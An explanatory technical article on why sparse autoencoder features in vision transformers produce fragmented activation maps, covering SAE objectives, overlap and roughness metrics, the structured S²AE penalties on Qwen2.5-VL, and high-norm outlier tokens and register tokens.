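# Why dictionary features in vision transformers fragment across image regions

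## How image features are learned, and what it means for them to fragment

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Such networks are used to classify photographs, outline objects and process images for chatbots. The network represents each patch as a long list of unlabeled numbers. To interpret these numbers, researchers often train a second, much simpler network on them, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE learns a large dictionary of vectors and rewrites each patch's numbers as a sum of a few dictionary entries. Ideally, each entry, or feature, represents one visual concept, such as grass or a dog's nose.

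If this worked cleanly, marking every patch where the grass feature is active would colour in the grass. Instead, the marked area often has gaps, adjoining patches of one lawn activate different features, or the grass feature is active on a bench. These failures are called fragmentation. The vision transformer may itself hold the information in a scattered way, so that the broken map reflects the network. Or the SAE may cause the breaks by splitting up information that the network holds whole.

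### From image to patch tokens

The standard design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which applied the transformer, an architecture from machine translation, to images with as few changes as possible. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches 14 pixels wide, gives 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches. Each patch holds 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours), which a learned matrix turns into a vector of fixed length, 768 in the mid-sized models. The network then adds a position embedding, a learned vector specific to one slot in the grid. The result is called a patch token, and the vector in the same slot at every later layer is also called a patch token.

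A "class" token, which belongs to no patch, is processed alongside the patch tokens and ends up as a summary of the image. Some newer models also add a few register tokens, extra inputs where the network can store image-wide information. One version of DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on unlabelled photographs, has four register tokens, which brings its total to 261 tokens.

Each layer then does two things. A small feed-forward network transforms every token separately, and self-attention mixes information between tokens. For the mixing, the network multiplies each token by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The weight that token i gives to token j depends on the dot product of i's query with j's key, and a softmax makes i's weights positive and forces them to sum to one. The output for i is the weighted average of all the values:

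A = softmax(QKᵀ / √h), output = AV

where h is the length of a query. Several such "heads" run in parallel, and the layer adds their combined output to the token that was already there.

The formula does not confine a token to its neighbourhood. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head gathers information. Some heads in the lowest layers already covered most of the image, while others stayed local, and the distances grew with depth. The design also includes almost no information about the image's two-dimensional structure, so the network has to learn which patches are adjacent.

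After a dozen layers, the token in row 5, column 9 holds information from all over the image, not just from its own 14-pixel square. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) points out that the patch on which a feature fires therefore need not contain the evidence that made it fire. A feature map shows where in the token grid the network keeps a piece of information, which may be some distance from where the information came from.

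### A sum of a few directions

Dictionary methods rest on an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation x, meaning one token's vector at some chosen layer, is roughly a weighted sum of a few vectors from a fixed dictionary:

x ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₙvₙ

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions. The dictionary has far more vectors than x has dimensions. Any two of these unit-length vectors are nearly perpendicular, meaning that their dot product, ignoring sign, is below some small number ε. At most k of the weights are nonzero, with k far smaller than n. In the paper's dictionary for DINOv2, x had 768 dimensions, n was 32,000 and k was 8.

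A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Their small overlaps do little harm as long as few directions are active at once. Real networks may not fit this hypothesis. Fel and colleagues adopted it as a working baseline and then found signs that DINOv2's representations are partly dense, with structure that a sparse sum doesn't capture. An SAE returns a sparse answer even where the hypothesis fails, because it can only produce sparse answers.

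The SAE itself is small. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give as the baseline for language models, and which Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, apply to patch tokens, it has an encoder and a decoder (the letters here are simplified):

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

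x̂ = Dz + b

The matrix E has one row per feature. The row's dot product with the centred activation, plus an offset from c, gives that feature's score, and the ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The columns of D are the dictionary vectors, so the decoder simply adds them up in the proportions that z prescribes. Training leaves the vision transformer untouched and adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

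‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is λ times the sum of the feature strengths, and it pushes most of them to zero. Stevens and colleagues trained the SAE on patch vectors drawn at random from many images, so it received each patch without its surroundings.

The penalty has two drawbacks, as Gao and colleagues explain. It shrinks every active feature towards zero, including those that ought to be strong, and it controls the number of active features only indirectly, so that researchers have to find a suitable λ by trial. They therefore went back to a rule from Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*: compute all the scores, keep the k largest, set the rest to zero. The penalty then drops out and only the reconstruction error remains. The number k is the sparsity budget. (For SAEs without a fixed k, researchers report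 the average number of active features, written L0.)

The top-k rule alone can leave a gap in a feature's map. Suppose k is 2, and on a patch of a horse's flank the encoder gives 2.4 to "horse", 1.9 to "brown" and 0.7 to "grass". The rule keeps "horse" and "brown". A strap crosses the next patch, where "horse" again gets 2.4 but "leather" gets 3.0 and "buckle" 2.6, so the rule sets "horse" to zero. The gap appears because other features scored higher, and the token may hold just as much evidence of a horse as before.

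The usual measure of an SAE's reconstruction quality is R², the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction preserves, which rises with the budget of active features per patch. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, trained ordinary top-k SAEs on DINOv2 and got an R² of about 70% with 16 active features per patch and 91% with 256. When the budget is small enough for people to read the features, a good part of each token therefore remains unexplained.

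### Drawing the map

To draw an activation map, a researcher runs an image through the backbone (the pretrained vision network under study), encodes every patch token with the SAE and picks one feature. The researcher then arranges that feature's 256 activations, one per patch, in the 16 by 16 grid and overlays them on the image. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, did this for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They use the activations as a soft segmentation mask, multiplying each image patch by the feature's activation there so that inactive patches go dark.

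Counting hits and misses requires a threshold to mark each patch as active or inactive. Lim and colleagues use a small positive number when they count active patches, while Mencattini and colleagues count anything above zero. With a threshold of zero, an activation of 0.05 counts as much as one of 5, so raising the threshold slightly can remove faint stray patches. Lowering the threshold can't fill a hole where the ReLU or the top-k rule has set the value to exactly zero.

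Some features cover whole objects. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, and looked for the features that best matched the labels in ADE20K, a collection of scenes with hand-drawn object outlines. Their best features for "person" and "toilet" fired on the entire object, whereas the best "person" component from principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, did not do so consistently. These features were the best matches among 16,384, and the SAE had about 379 features active on an average patch, which is a large number. The result shows that whole-object features exist, but not how common they are.

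### Four forms of fragmentation

"Fragmented" refers to several defects, which may have different causes. Mencattini and colleagues name three, and a fourth is prominent in work on vision-language models.

The most obvious kind of fragmentation is a hole. A horse feature, for example, fires on the head, the legs and most of the body, but not on a few patches in the middle. These false negatives are especially bad for someone using the feature as a horse detector, because the missed patches are clearly part of the horse.

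The strongest feature may also change from patch to patch within a region. If we colour each patch by its strongest feature, the wall appears as a patchwork of three or four features instead of one block. The defect is in the code as a whole, and each feature might look tolerable if drawn alone.

A concept may also have no single feature. Instead, several features share it, either within one image, where one covers a rabbit's ears and another its face, or across images, where different dog breeds have separate features. In the dog example, the concept is fragmented even though every feature's map can be free of holes. Researchers call the division of a broad concept among narrower features "feature splitting".

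The remaining form is the reverse, where one feature is active on unrelated regions. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, show a feature in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL that fits a park bench but is also active on the grass. The regions must differ in content, and deciding whether they do takes human judgement or a set of labels. Two horses at opposite ends of a field don't count, since a good horse feature should fire on both.

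### Scores for overlap and roughness

Two scores compare a yes-or-no map with the true outline of an object. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of patches in both the map and the outline by the number in either. If the object covers 6 patches, and the feature fires on 3 of them and on 1 patch outside, the two areas share 3 patches and together cover 7, so the IoU is 3/7, or about 0.43.

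F1 counts the shared patches twice:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

With 3 hits, 1 false alarm and 3 misses, F1 is 6/10, or 0.6. It is the harmonic mean of precision (3 of the 4 active patches lie on the object) and recall (3 of the object's 6 patches are found). For any one pair of map and outline, either score can be computed from the other, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Liao and colleagues use IoU to match features to regions. Mencattini and colleagues use F1, pooled over all the images that contain a class, and keep the best feature for each class.

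Neither score distinguishes between kinds of error. A feature that fires on only half of the six-patch object gets an IoU of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, and so does a feature that fires on the whole object plus six patches of lawn. If two features each cover a different half of the object, each gets these same scores even though together they match it perfectly, because each score is computed for one feature at a time. The scores also don't depend on how the hits are arranged, so three hits in a row score the same as three with gaps between them.

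Roughness measures how a feature's active patches are arranged. It is the sum of the squared differences between the values of neighbouring patches. On a strip of four patches, the maps 1,1,0,0 and 1,0,1,0 both have two active patches, but the first changes once and has roughness 1, while the second changes three times and has roughness 3. Its technical name is Dirichlet energy, and Mencattini and colleagues define it with an adjustable weight for each pair of neighbours and a sum over all the features.

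On a full 16 by 16 grid the contrast is much larger. If only patches that share a side count as neighbours, a map that fills the left half has roughness 16 and a checkerboard has 480. Mencattini and colleagues count all patches within two horizontal or vertical steps as neighbours. That raises the half-filled map's roughness to 78 and leaves the checkerboard's at 480, so the size of the gap depends partly on which patches count as neighbours.

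Low roughness alone doesn't make a map good, since an empty map has no roughness at all. Roughness also increases with the strength of the activations, so 2,2,0,0 scores 4, higher than the more fragmented 1,0,1,0. Comparisons are therefore fair only between maps of similar strength. Some objects, such as a picket fence, should also produce a rough map. Roughness is informative alongside F1 or IoU, which measure how well the map matches an actual object.

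### Real computation or artifact

A fragmented pattern is part of the model's computation if the network's later layers or its readouts (small trained maps from tokens to an answer, such as a class label or a segmentation) use it. The pattern is an artifact if it changes when the dictionary changes but the network stays the same.

The direct way to test whether a feature is used is to intervene on it. Stevens and colleagues encode an activation with the SAE and record the reconstruction error. They then change the strength of one feature, decode, add the error back, and compare the readout's output before and after. The new activation is x + D(z′ − z), where x is the original activation, D is the dictionary, and z and z′ are the feature strengths before and after the edit. Because the error is added back, the activation moves only along the edited feature's dictionary vector. With such edits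 on a segmentation readout, they suppressed concepts such as sand or grass while the rest of the scene kept its labels.

Testing fragmentation requires a more local edit than that. Turning a feature off everywhere tests whether its direction matters to the output, but not whether the holes matter. To test the fragmentation itself, a researcher would fill in the missing patches, or silence only the stray ones, and check whether the output changes. The test also needs a control, because pushing an activation along almost any direction changes a linear readout by some amount. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained SAEs with versions in which they held the feature directions or the activation patterns to random values. The random versions scored 0.73 on causal editing, and the trained ones scored 0.72.

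The readout's weights provide a second kind of evidence that a feature is used. Fel and colleagues multiply a feature's average strength by its alignment with the readout. They find that classifiers on DINOv2 use features that fire everywhere except on the object in question, so the maps of these features have a hole where the object is.

Researchers can test for an artifact by keeping the backbone fixed and retraining the dictionary with a different random seed, dictionary size, sparsity budget or objective. Fel and colleagues note that plain SAEs often learn different features even when only the random seed changes. Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues on synthetic data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

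Stability across seeds doesn't rule out a bias in the objective, however, because every run shares that objective and the bias can produce the same holes each time. Exposing the bias requires changing the objective. It can also help to replace the network with one that has random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used this null model and found that SAE features from untrained transformers got interpretability scores surprisingly close to those from trained ones. A pattern that also appears with random weights can't be something the network learned, though it may still accurately describe what the architecture does with its input.

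A division between features can be real in the network even though its appearance on the map depends on how the dictionary was trained. For example, a network may represent a rabbit's ears and face along separate directions and use both in later layers, while the size of the dictionary determines whether an SAE shows them as two features or merges them into one.

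## Qwen2.5-VL: features that cover disjoint regions in a vision-language model

The bench feature that also fires on grass comes from Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model that takes images and text and replies in text. Liao and colleagues found it with an ordinary top-k SAE. They then changed the SAE's loss to discourage such scattered firing but did not change the model, so any improvement in the maps must come from the dictionary.

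### One dictionary for patches and words

Qwen2.5-VL consists of a vision transformer followed by a language model. The vision transformer processes the image in patches 14 pixels wide. A small connecting network then merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one vector and passes it to the language model, which processes it alongside the words of the prompt. In the 7-billion-parameter version, a vector has 1,280 numbers in the vision transformer and 3,584 in the language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

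The study's SAEs take vectors of 3,584 numbers, so they describe the language model's layers. There, each "patch" covers 28 by 28 pixels and has already passed through all 32 layers of the vision transformer, so the results may not apply to a vision transformer on its own.

Liao and colleagues trained one SAE at each of layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of the 28-layer language model. Each SAE has 114,688 features, 32 times the dimension of the activation vector, and at most 256 of them fire on any token. Image patches and caption words go through the same SAE, so a single feature can respond to both. Feature 602, for example, fires on photographs of dogs and on the words "puppy" and "dog".

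### Stray patches and gaps

The bench is one of several examples from layer 5. A feature for a hat also fires on the wearer's black suit, probably because the colours are similar, and a feature for a chair also fires on its surroundings. But a feature for a banana covers only part of the fruit. Liao and colleagues attribute these errors to the loss, which contains nothing that links a patch to its neighbours, as Mencattini and colleagues also point out.

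For each region of a photograph, the researchers picked the feature whose active patches overlapped the region most, as measured by IoU. The "bench feature" is therefore only the best match for one bench in one picture. It might be a feature for parks, in which case it should fire on the grass, and only its behaviour over many images could show which it is. The banana is better evidence because the search considered every active feature and still returned a patchy map. This means no single feature both covered the banana and stayed off everything else.

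### Grouping patches by attention and distance

The remedy, a structured sparse autoencoder (S²AE), requires an estimate of which patches belong together. Liao and colleagues had no hand-drawn outlines for their training images, so they derived the regions from the model's own attention, assuming that patches of one object attend to each other more than to other patches.

They begin by averaging the attention weights between image patches over the layers, which gives a matrix Ā. A token in this language model can draw only on tokens that come before it, so attention between two patches runs one way, and adding the transposed matrix makes it symmetric. A minus sign turns strong attention into a short distance, and a rescaling puts every row between 0 and 1:

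dᴬ = norm(−(Ā + Āᵀ))

Attention alone produced ragged regions with outlying patches far from the rest. They therefore brought in dˢ, the number of horizontal and vertical steps between two patches, also rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The final distance between two patches is

d = dᴬ × (dˢ)^α, with α = 0.02

A clustering procedure starts with every patch as its own region and keeps merging the closest ones until 20 regions remain.

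Because the exponent is so small, position has only a mild influence. The spatial factor is 0.93 for two patches a thirtieth of the maximum distance apart and 1 for the most distant pair. Position still changes the regions, probably because most pairs of patches exchange very little attention, so their attention distances are all close to 1 and a difference of a few per cent can decide the next merge. *BlindSight* (2025) reports attention sinks after switches from text to image in Qwen2-VL, which would bring these distances even closer together if the sinks fell on image patches. In a trial on 50 images, values of α between 0.01 and 0.02 gave the best balance between regions that were compact on the grid and regions whose patches attended to each other. A region can still consist of separate pieces, because two distant patches with strong mutual attention remain close under the combined measure.

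### Two penalties

S²AE adds two terms to the loss, both built from one quantity. For region g and feature j, let s_gj be the square root of the number of patches in the region on which the feature fires. Liao and colleagues count patches and ignore the strength of the activations, so that the penalties act on where a feature fires without shrinking it. With N features and G regions, the terms are

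exclusive sparsity = (1/N) Σⱼ (Σ_g s_gj)²

group sparsity = (1/G) Σ_g Σⱼ s_gj

and they enter the loss with weights of 0.1 and 0.01.

Suppose one feature covers four patches in each of four regions. Leaving out the constants 1/N and 1/G, each s is 2 and their sum is 8, so the exclusive sparsity term is 64 and the group sparsity term is 8. If each region has its own feature instead, the exclusive term drops to 4 × 2² = 16, while the group term stays at 8. The exclusive term thus pushes the dictionary to use different features for different regions, which should stop the bench feature from also covering grass.

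Of the penalties, only group sparsity is lower when the patches of one object share a feature. The exclusive sparsity penalty is 16 whether one feature is active on all 16 patches of a region or a different feature is active on each patch. The group sparsity penalty is 4 in the first case and 16 in the second.

Both terms increase whenever a feature fires on another patch, so neither rewards filling a hole. Group sparsity only makes the increase smaller for a feature that is already active in the region. Extending such a feature from 15 patches to 16 adds 0.13, whereas activating a new feature adds 1. A hole closes only if reconstruction still requires some feature on that patch and the feature active on neighboring patches adds the smallest penalty of those available.

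### Better overlap with the regions

To score the result, Liao and colleagues took 5,000 images and compared each active feature's map with all 20 regions of the image. They kept each feature's highest IoU and averaged these over the active features. At layer 15, the average rose from 0.516 with the plain SAE to 0.594 with S²AE, and the mean gain over the four layers was about 0.06. The number of active features per token fell from 256 to between 180 and 215, depending on the layer. Explained variance (R²) stayed above 0.99. In the pictures, the feature chosen for the hat no longer fires on the suit, and the banana's map is much more complete.

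The two dictionaries reconstruct the same activations almost equally well, but their features fire in different image regions. Reconstruction evidently puts only a loose constraint on where features fire, and the plain SAE's particular pattern comes from its training. This is the study's best evidence that some of the scatter is an artifact. It would be stronger if the researchers had also silenced the bench feature on the grass alone and checked whether the model's answers changed.

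The IoU gain is harder to interpret because the regions that Liao and colleagues call "ground truth labels" come from the same grouping that supplies the training penalty. Penalizing an SAE's features for extending outside these regions will teach them to stay inside. The score would probably have gone up even if the clustering had cut each photograph into 20 meaningless blobs. Outlines drawn by people, like the ones from ADE20K that Beattie and colleagues used for DINOv3, would have provided an independent check.

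The comparison has other gaps. S²AE uses about a fifth fewer active features than the plain SAE, and the study doesn't include a plain SAE with that smaller number. The average can also rise because badly fitting features stop activating, even if the remaining ones don't improve. The study gives no chance level for the best of 20 overlaps, and it doesn't repeat the experiment with other random seeds to show how much the score varies between runs.

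### Less agreement within a region

The study contains a second measure, which comes closer to the patchwork form of fragmentation. For two patches in the same region, it is the IoU of their sets of active features. Liao and colleagues averaged this over all pairs and tried each penalty alone:

| Training | Overlap of features with regions | Agreement between patches of one region |
|---|---|---|
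| Plain SAE | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive sparsity only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group sparsity only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both (S²AE) | 0.555 | 0.153 |

Exclusive sparsity alone gives the best overlap, better than the full method, but by far the worst agreement. This is expected from the form of the penalties, since the exclusive sparsity term does not depend on whether patches in a region share features. Adding group sparsity recovers about half of the lost agreement. Liao and colleagues describe the combination as a balance between the two goals, but its agreement is worse than that of the plain SAE they set out to improve. If two patches have the same number of active features, an agreement of 0.199 means they share about 33% of them, and 0.153 means about 27%.

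This need not mean that S²AE breaks up objects. Features that fire across the whole image are active on every patch of every region, so they raise agreement while matching no region well. Exclusive sparsity penalises these features, and losing them would lower agreement even if the maps of objects had become cleaner. Also measuring agreement between patches of different regions would have distinguished between these two explanations. The results are evidence of fewer stray activations, but not that neighbouring patches now share more features.

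### Fewer features that link image and text

Patches and words share a dictionary, so Liao and colleagues expected cleaner image maps to give features a clearer meaning in text too. To test this, they collected ten images and ten captions on which each feature fired strongly. One language model described the active parts of each image. Another summarised the descriptions into one concept for images and one for text, then rated how well the two agreed.

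A feature counts as consistent if its rating is above zero. This is lenient, because the rating model is instructed to give 0.5 to a pair like "chihuahua" and "malamute". The researchers also favoured images where the feature matched one of the clustered regions, which screens out some scattered activations before any model processes them.

By this measure, the share of consistent features at layer 5 rose from 29.4% to 33.7%, with smaller gains at the deeper layers. The percentages refer only to features that got a concept for both images and text, however, and S²AE has fewer of those. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of consistent features among all those for which the models found some concept:

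| Layer | Concept for both image and text | Of these, consistent | Consistent among all | Monosemanticity of image-only features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% → 72.1% | 29.4% → 33.7% | 22.7% → 24.3% | 0.495 → 0.517 |
| 10 | 77.0% → 48.2% | 32.7% → 36.6% | 25.2% → 17.6% | 0.487 → 0.445 |
| 15 | 68.1% → 40.4% | 32.2% → 34.8% | 21.9% → 14.1% | 0.479 → 0.441 |
| 20 | 65.6% → 54.9% | 30.8% → 31.9% | 20.2% → 17.5% | 0.470 → 0.454 |

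At three of the four layers, the dictionary has a smaller share of features that mean the same thing in pictures and in words. Most of the lost share goes to image-only features, which grow from 27% to 58% at layer 15. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar tendency in standard SAEs on CLIP, whose dictionaries split into vectors for images and vectors for text. Exclusive sparsity may strengthen this tendency because it encourages separate features for separate regions, many of which have no corresponding word.

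The last column measures monosemanticity, the degree to which a feature responds to one kind of thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) introduced the score. A separate image network turns every image into a vector, and the score averages the cosine similarity between these vectors over all pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs on which the feature fires strongly. S²AE raises the score at every layer for features that respond to both images and text, but lowers it at layers 10, 15 and 20 for image-only features.

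Some of the apparent gain may come from features changing category. Averaging the image scores of the two kinds of features, weighted by their shares, gives an overall score that rises at layer 5, from 0.507 to 0.538, and falls slightly at the other three layers (from 0.488 to 0.473 at layer 15). Differences this small are also hard for people to notice. When Pach and colleagues asked people which of two sets of images was more uniform, their answers matched the score 79.0% of the time overall, but only 55.7% of the time when the scores differed by less than 0.1. Guessing would give 50%. Pach and colleagues also found that sparser dictionaries tend to score higher, which is another reason to include a plain SAE with S²AE's smaller budget in the comparison.

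### The penalties in a second study

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later provided a partly independent test. The project needed features with compact maps to trace a model's answers back to its training examples. It reused the grouping and both penalties, but divided by the size of each region so that large regions wouldn't be penalized more, and applied them to Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, two newer vision-language models with about 2 billion parameters each.

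With Qwen3-VL on photographs taken by blind people, the penalties reduced the average feature's coverage of the image from 31% to 12%. The maps also became somewhat more connected. Yao and colleagues divided the number of separate pieces in each map by the number in a random map with equally many active patches, and this ratio fell from 0.641 to 0.574. Because the two maps are the same size, the improvement doesn't come only from features firing on fewer patches.

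The features became less meaningful, though. Yao and colleagues measured coherence by comparing the DINOv2 representations of the patches where a feature fires with those of random patches from the same images. The coherence advantage over random patches fell from 0.0139 to 0.0049. They also silenced each feature on its active patches and measured how much harder it became for the model to predict the word most closely associated with the feature. This effect, minus that of a control feature with a similar number of active patches, fell from 0.048 to 0.012. The share of features that respond about equally to images and text fell from 22.5% to 5.5%, consistent with the result in Qwen2.5-VL.

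The features with tidier maps thus had less influence on the text the model generated. Small maps alone don't explain this weaker influence. When Yao and colleagues added a further term that ties each phrase of a caption to the image region it attends to most, the average map shrank again, to 8% of the image, yet coherence rose to 0.0214 and the effect on the associated word to 0.084, both better than with the plain SAE. A penalty on spread seems to need another source of information about what a region contains. Without one, training can produce compact features that matter little to the model's output.

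Yao and colleagues also show why high reconstruction quality isn't enough. They ran the models with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations, a check that Liao and colleagues didn't report. With the SAE at layer 19 of Gemma 4, accuracy on questions about images fell only from 59.1% to 58.7%, but with the SAE at layer 12 it fell to 33.2%.

### Glasses on two tables

One photograph in the S²AE study shows drinking glasses on a near table and a far one. The plain SAE's best feature misses the glass on the far table, while the S²AE feature fires on the glasses on both tables. The S²AE feature's map is better, even though inactive patches split it into two regions.

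A concept can therefore cover disconnected regions of an image without its feature being fragmented. If a feature represents glasses in general, its map should have one region for each separate glass in view, and a map with a single region is wrong when there are several. A feature that represents one particular glass needs only one region. Before calling a map fragmented, a researcher has to decide whether the feature represents a kind of thing or an individual one.

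Liao and colleagues apply different standards to objects in the same photograph. They praise S²AE for covering the glasses on both tables, but also for separating one person from another where the plain SAE has a feature that fires on people in general. Both judgements follow the clustered regions, which evidently group the glasses together but separate the people. By the standard applied to the glasses, a feature that fires on only one of several people would be incomplete.

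Vision transformers themselves carry both kinds of information. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a small readout to tell from two patch tokens whether the patches belong to the same object. On DINOv2 it was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". In a picture of overlapping deer, it distinguished the animals and linked the separated parts of a single deer. The network can thus represent an object as one thing even when something in front of it separates its visible parts.

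The readout worked best when it multiplied the two tokens together, and worse when it first assigned each patch to an object and then compared the assignments. This is a problem for SAEs because they encode one patch at a time. A feature can easily represent "glass", but "part of the same glass as that patch over there" is a relation between two tokens, and may not correspond to any single feature.

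The relation also weakens with distance. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how likely such a readout is to link two patches of one object that lie d patches apart, and fitted the curve

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

In DINOv3, for objects of more than 64 patches, the probability falls from 0.74 within three patches to 0.50 beyond 22. The constant c, which remains at long range, seems to reflect the kind of object more than the individual object. The readout wrongly joins two objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points more often than two objects of different classes, and the gap persists at equal distances. Neither study tested whether the language-model layers of Qwen2.5-VL behave similarly. If they do, a feature that links glasses on two tables probably represents glasses in general.

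This affects any method that rewards compact maps. Suppose each glass covers four patches and one feature fires on all eight. If the clustering puts both glasses in one region, the exclusive sparsity penalty is 8. If it puts them in different regions, the penalty for the same correct map is 16, and the penalty is lowest when each glass has a separate feature. Counting the pieces of a map has a similar bias, because it penalizes the complete map for having two.

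## High-norm patches, attention sinks and register tokens

Changing an SAE's loss can repair a feature's activation map only if the tokens still hold the information the map should show. In many vision transformers, a few patch tokens hold little information about their own patches. A sky feature may fail to activate on a patch of clear sky because that patch's token no longer encodes sky. These tokens have much larger norms than their neighbours, so they are easy to find.

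In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) describe finding high-norm patches while investigating why LOST, an object-finding method, did badly on DINOv2. LOST locates objects by comparing patch vectors with one another, and it had worked well on DINOv2's predecessor, DINO. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spikes on single patches, mostly in empty background.

### Long vectors in plain background

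In the "giant" version of DINOv2, most patch tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100 at the output, but 2.37% had a norm above 150, or about six patches per image on a grid of 256. These high-norm tokens, or outliers, were roughly ten times as long as the others. They formed around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. Of the six model sizes that Darcet and colleagues examined, only the three largest had them.

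Outliers tended to form on patches that, before the first layer, closely resembled their four neighbours, as in a uniform background. They were also more common near the image border, probably because people usually put the object in the middle of a photograph.

The researchers then trained linear probes (readouts that compute a weighted sum of a token's numbers) on single tokens:

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
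|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Position of the patch (average distance from the truth) | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class of the image | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Model of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |

A classifier given one token from a plain part of the background can identify the model of a car 85.2% of the time, close to the 91.5% achieved with the class token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large networks reuse patches with redundant content to store image-wide information. These tokens still keep some local detail, since their position in the grid can be predicted 22.8% of the time, far better than chance.

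### Adding registers

To provide this storage, they trained the networks with extra inputs called register tokens, which they discarded at the output. The outlier patches disappeared in all three networks they tried: DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DeiT-III (a classifier trained on labelled images). One register was enough to remove the visible spikes, but they settled on four because ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more registers.

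Adding registers raised LOST's success rate on DINOv2 from 35.3% to 55.4% on one collection of photographs. With OpenCLIP the rate fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, although the registers had removed the outliers there too. The OpenCLIP test used the values from the attention layer, which looked smooth even without registers. Whether a patch looks like an outlier therefore depends on which of the network's vectors a researcher examines. The SAEs discussed here take the tokens themselves as input, and the outliers are clearly visible there.

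Darcet and colleagues also probed ordinary patches alone, in a model without registers and a model with four. With registers, position accuracy fell from 66.3% to 65.8% and pixel error rose from 15.9 to 16.0. Registers fixed the few high-norm patches but barely changed the information in the ordinary ones. They are therefore unlikely to fill gaps in a feature's map that fall on ordinary patches.

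### The neurons that create outliers

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the outliers to individual neurons in the feed-forward networks. In a mid-sized OpenCLIP model, the outliers appeared at layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on them. In the large DINOv2, they appeared at layer 17, with fewer than 25 such neurons. Immediately afterwards, the same patches received high attention. The outliers in these models therefore become attention sinks, which draw much of the attention regardless of what their patches show.

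Jiang and colleagues tested whether these "register neurons" cause the outliers by taking each neuron's highest activation in the image, copying it to a patch of their choice and setting the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier moved to the chosen patch, and they could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. The same edit on randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

They then moved the outliers out of the image and into an extra token initialized to zeros. This "test-time register" required no training. On DINOv2, it raised LOST's success rate from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers. The network does need the outliers somewhere, since switching the neurons off reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%.

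Jiang and colleagues also tested what an outlier does to its patch. A wrong word written on an object easily fools CLIP, and such attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time. Moving the outliers onto the patches with the writing cut the rate to 7.5%, and painting over the writing in the original image cut it to 7.6%. An outlier can therefore hide a patch's content from the rest of the network about as thoroughly as deleting the pixels. If a feature for written text has a hole at such a patch, the hole correctly reflects that later layers no longer use the text there.

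### Which networks have outliers

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the probing experiments. The gap in position accuracy was even larger on the giant DINOv2, at 45.5% for ordinary tokens and 7.6% for outliers. But model size did not reliably predict whether outliers would appear. Small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III had them, while the small and base versions of DINOv2 had none at the output. High-norm tokens behaved differently in transformers that merge patches or restrict attention to windows. In Swin, for example, these tokens clustered on meaningful regions of the image.

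Baxevanakis and colleagues also distinguish high attention from high norm, which Darcet and colleagues had treated as one property. In the large DINOv2, some patches drew a lot of attention from the class token without having unusually large norms at the output. Part of this difference may depend on where the norms are measured, since Jiang and colleagues found that the largest norms in the same model shrank at the last layer. When outliers are a suspected cause of a fragmented feature map, it is therefore useful to check the norms at the layer where the SAE reads its input.

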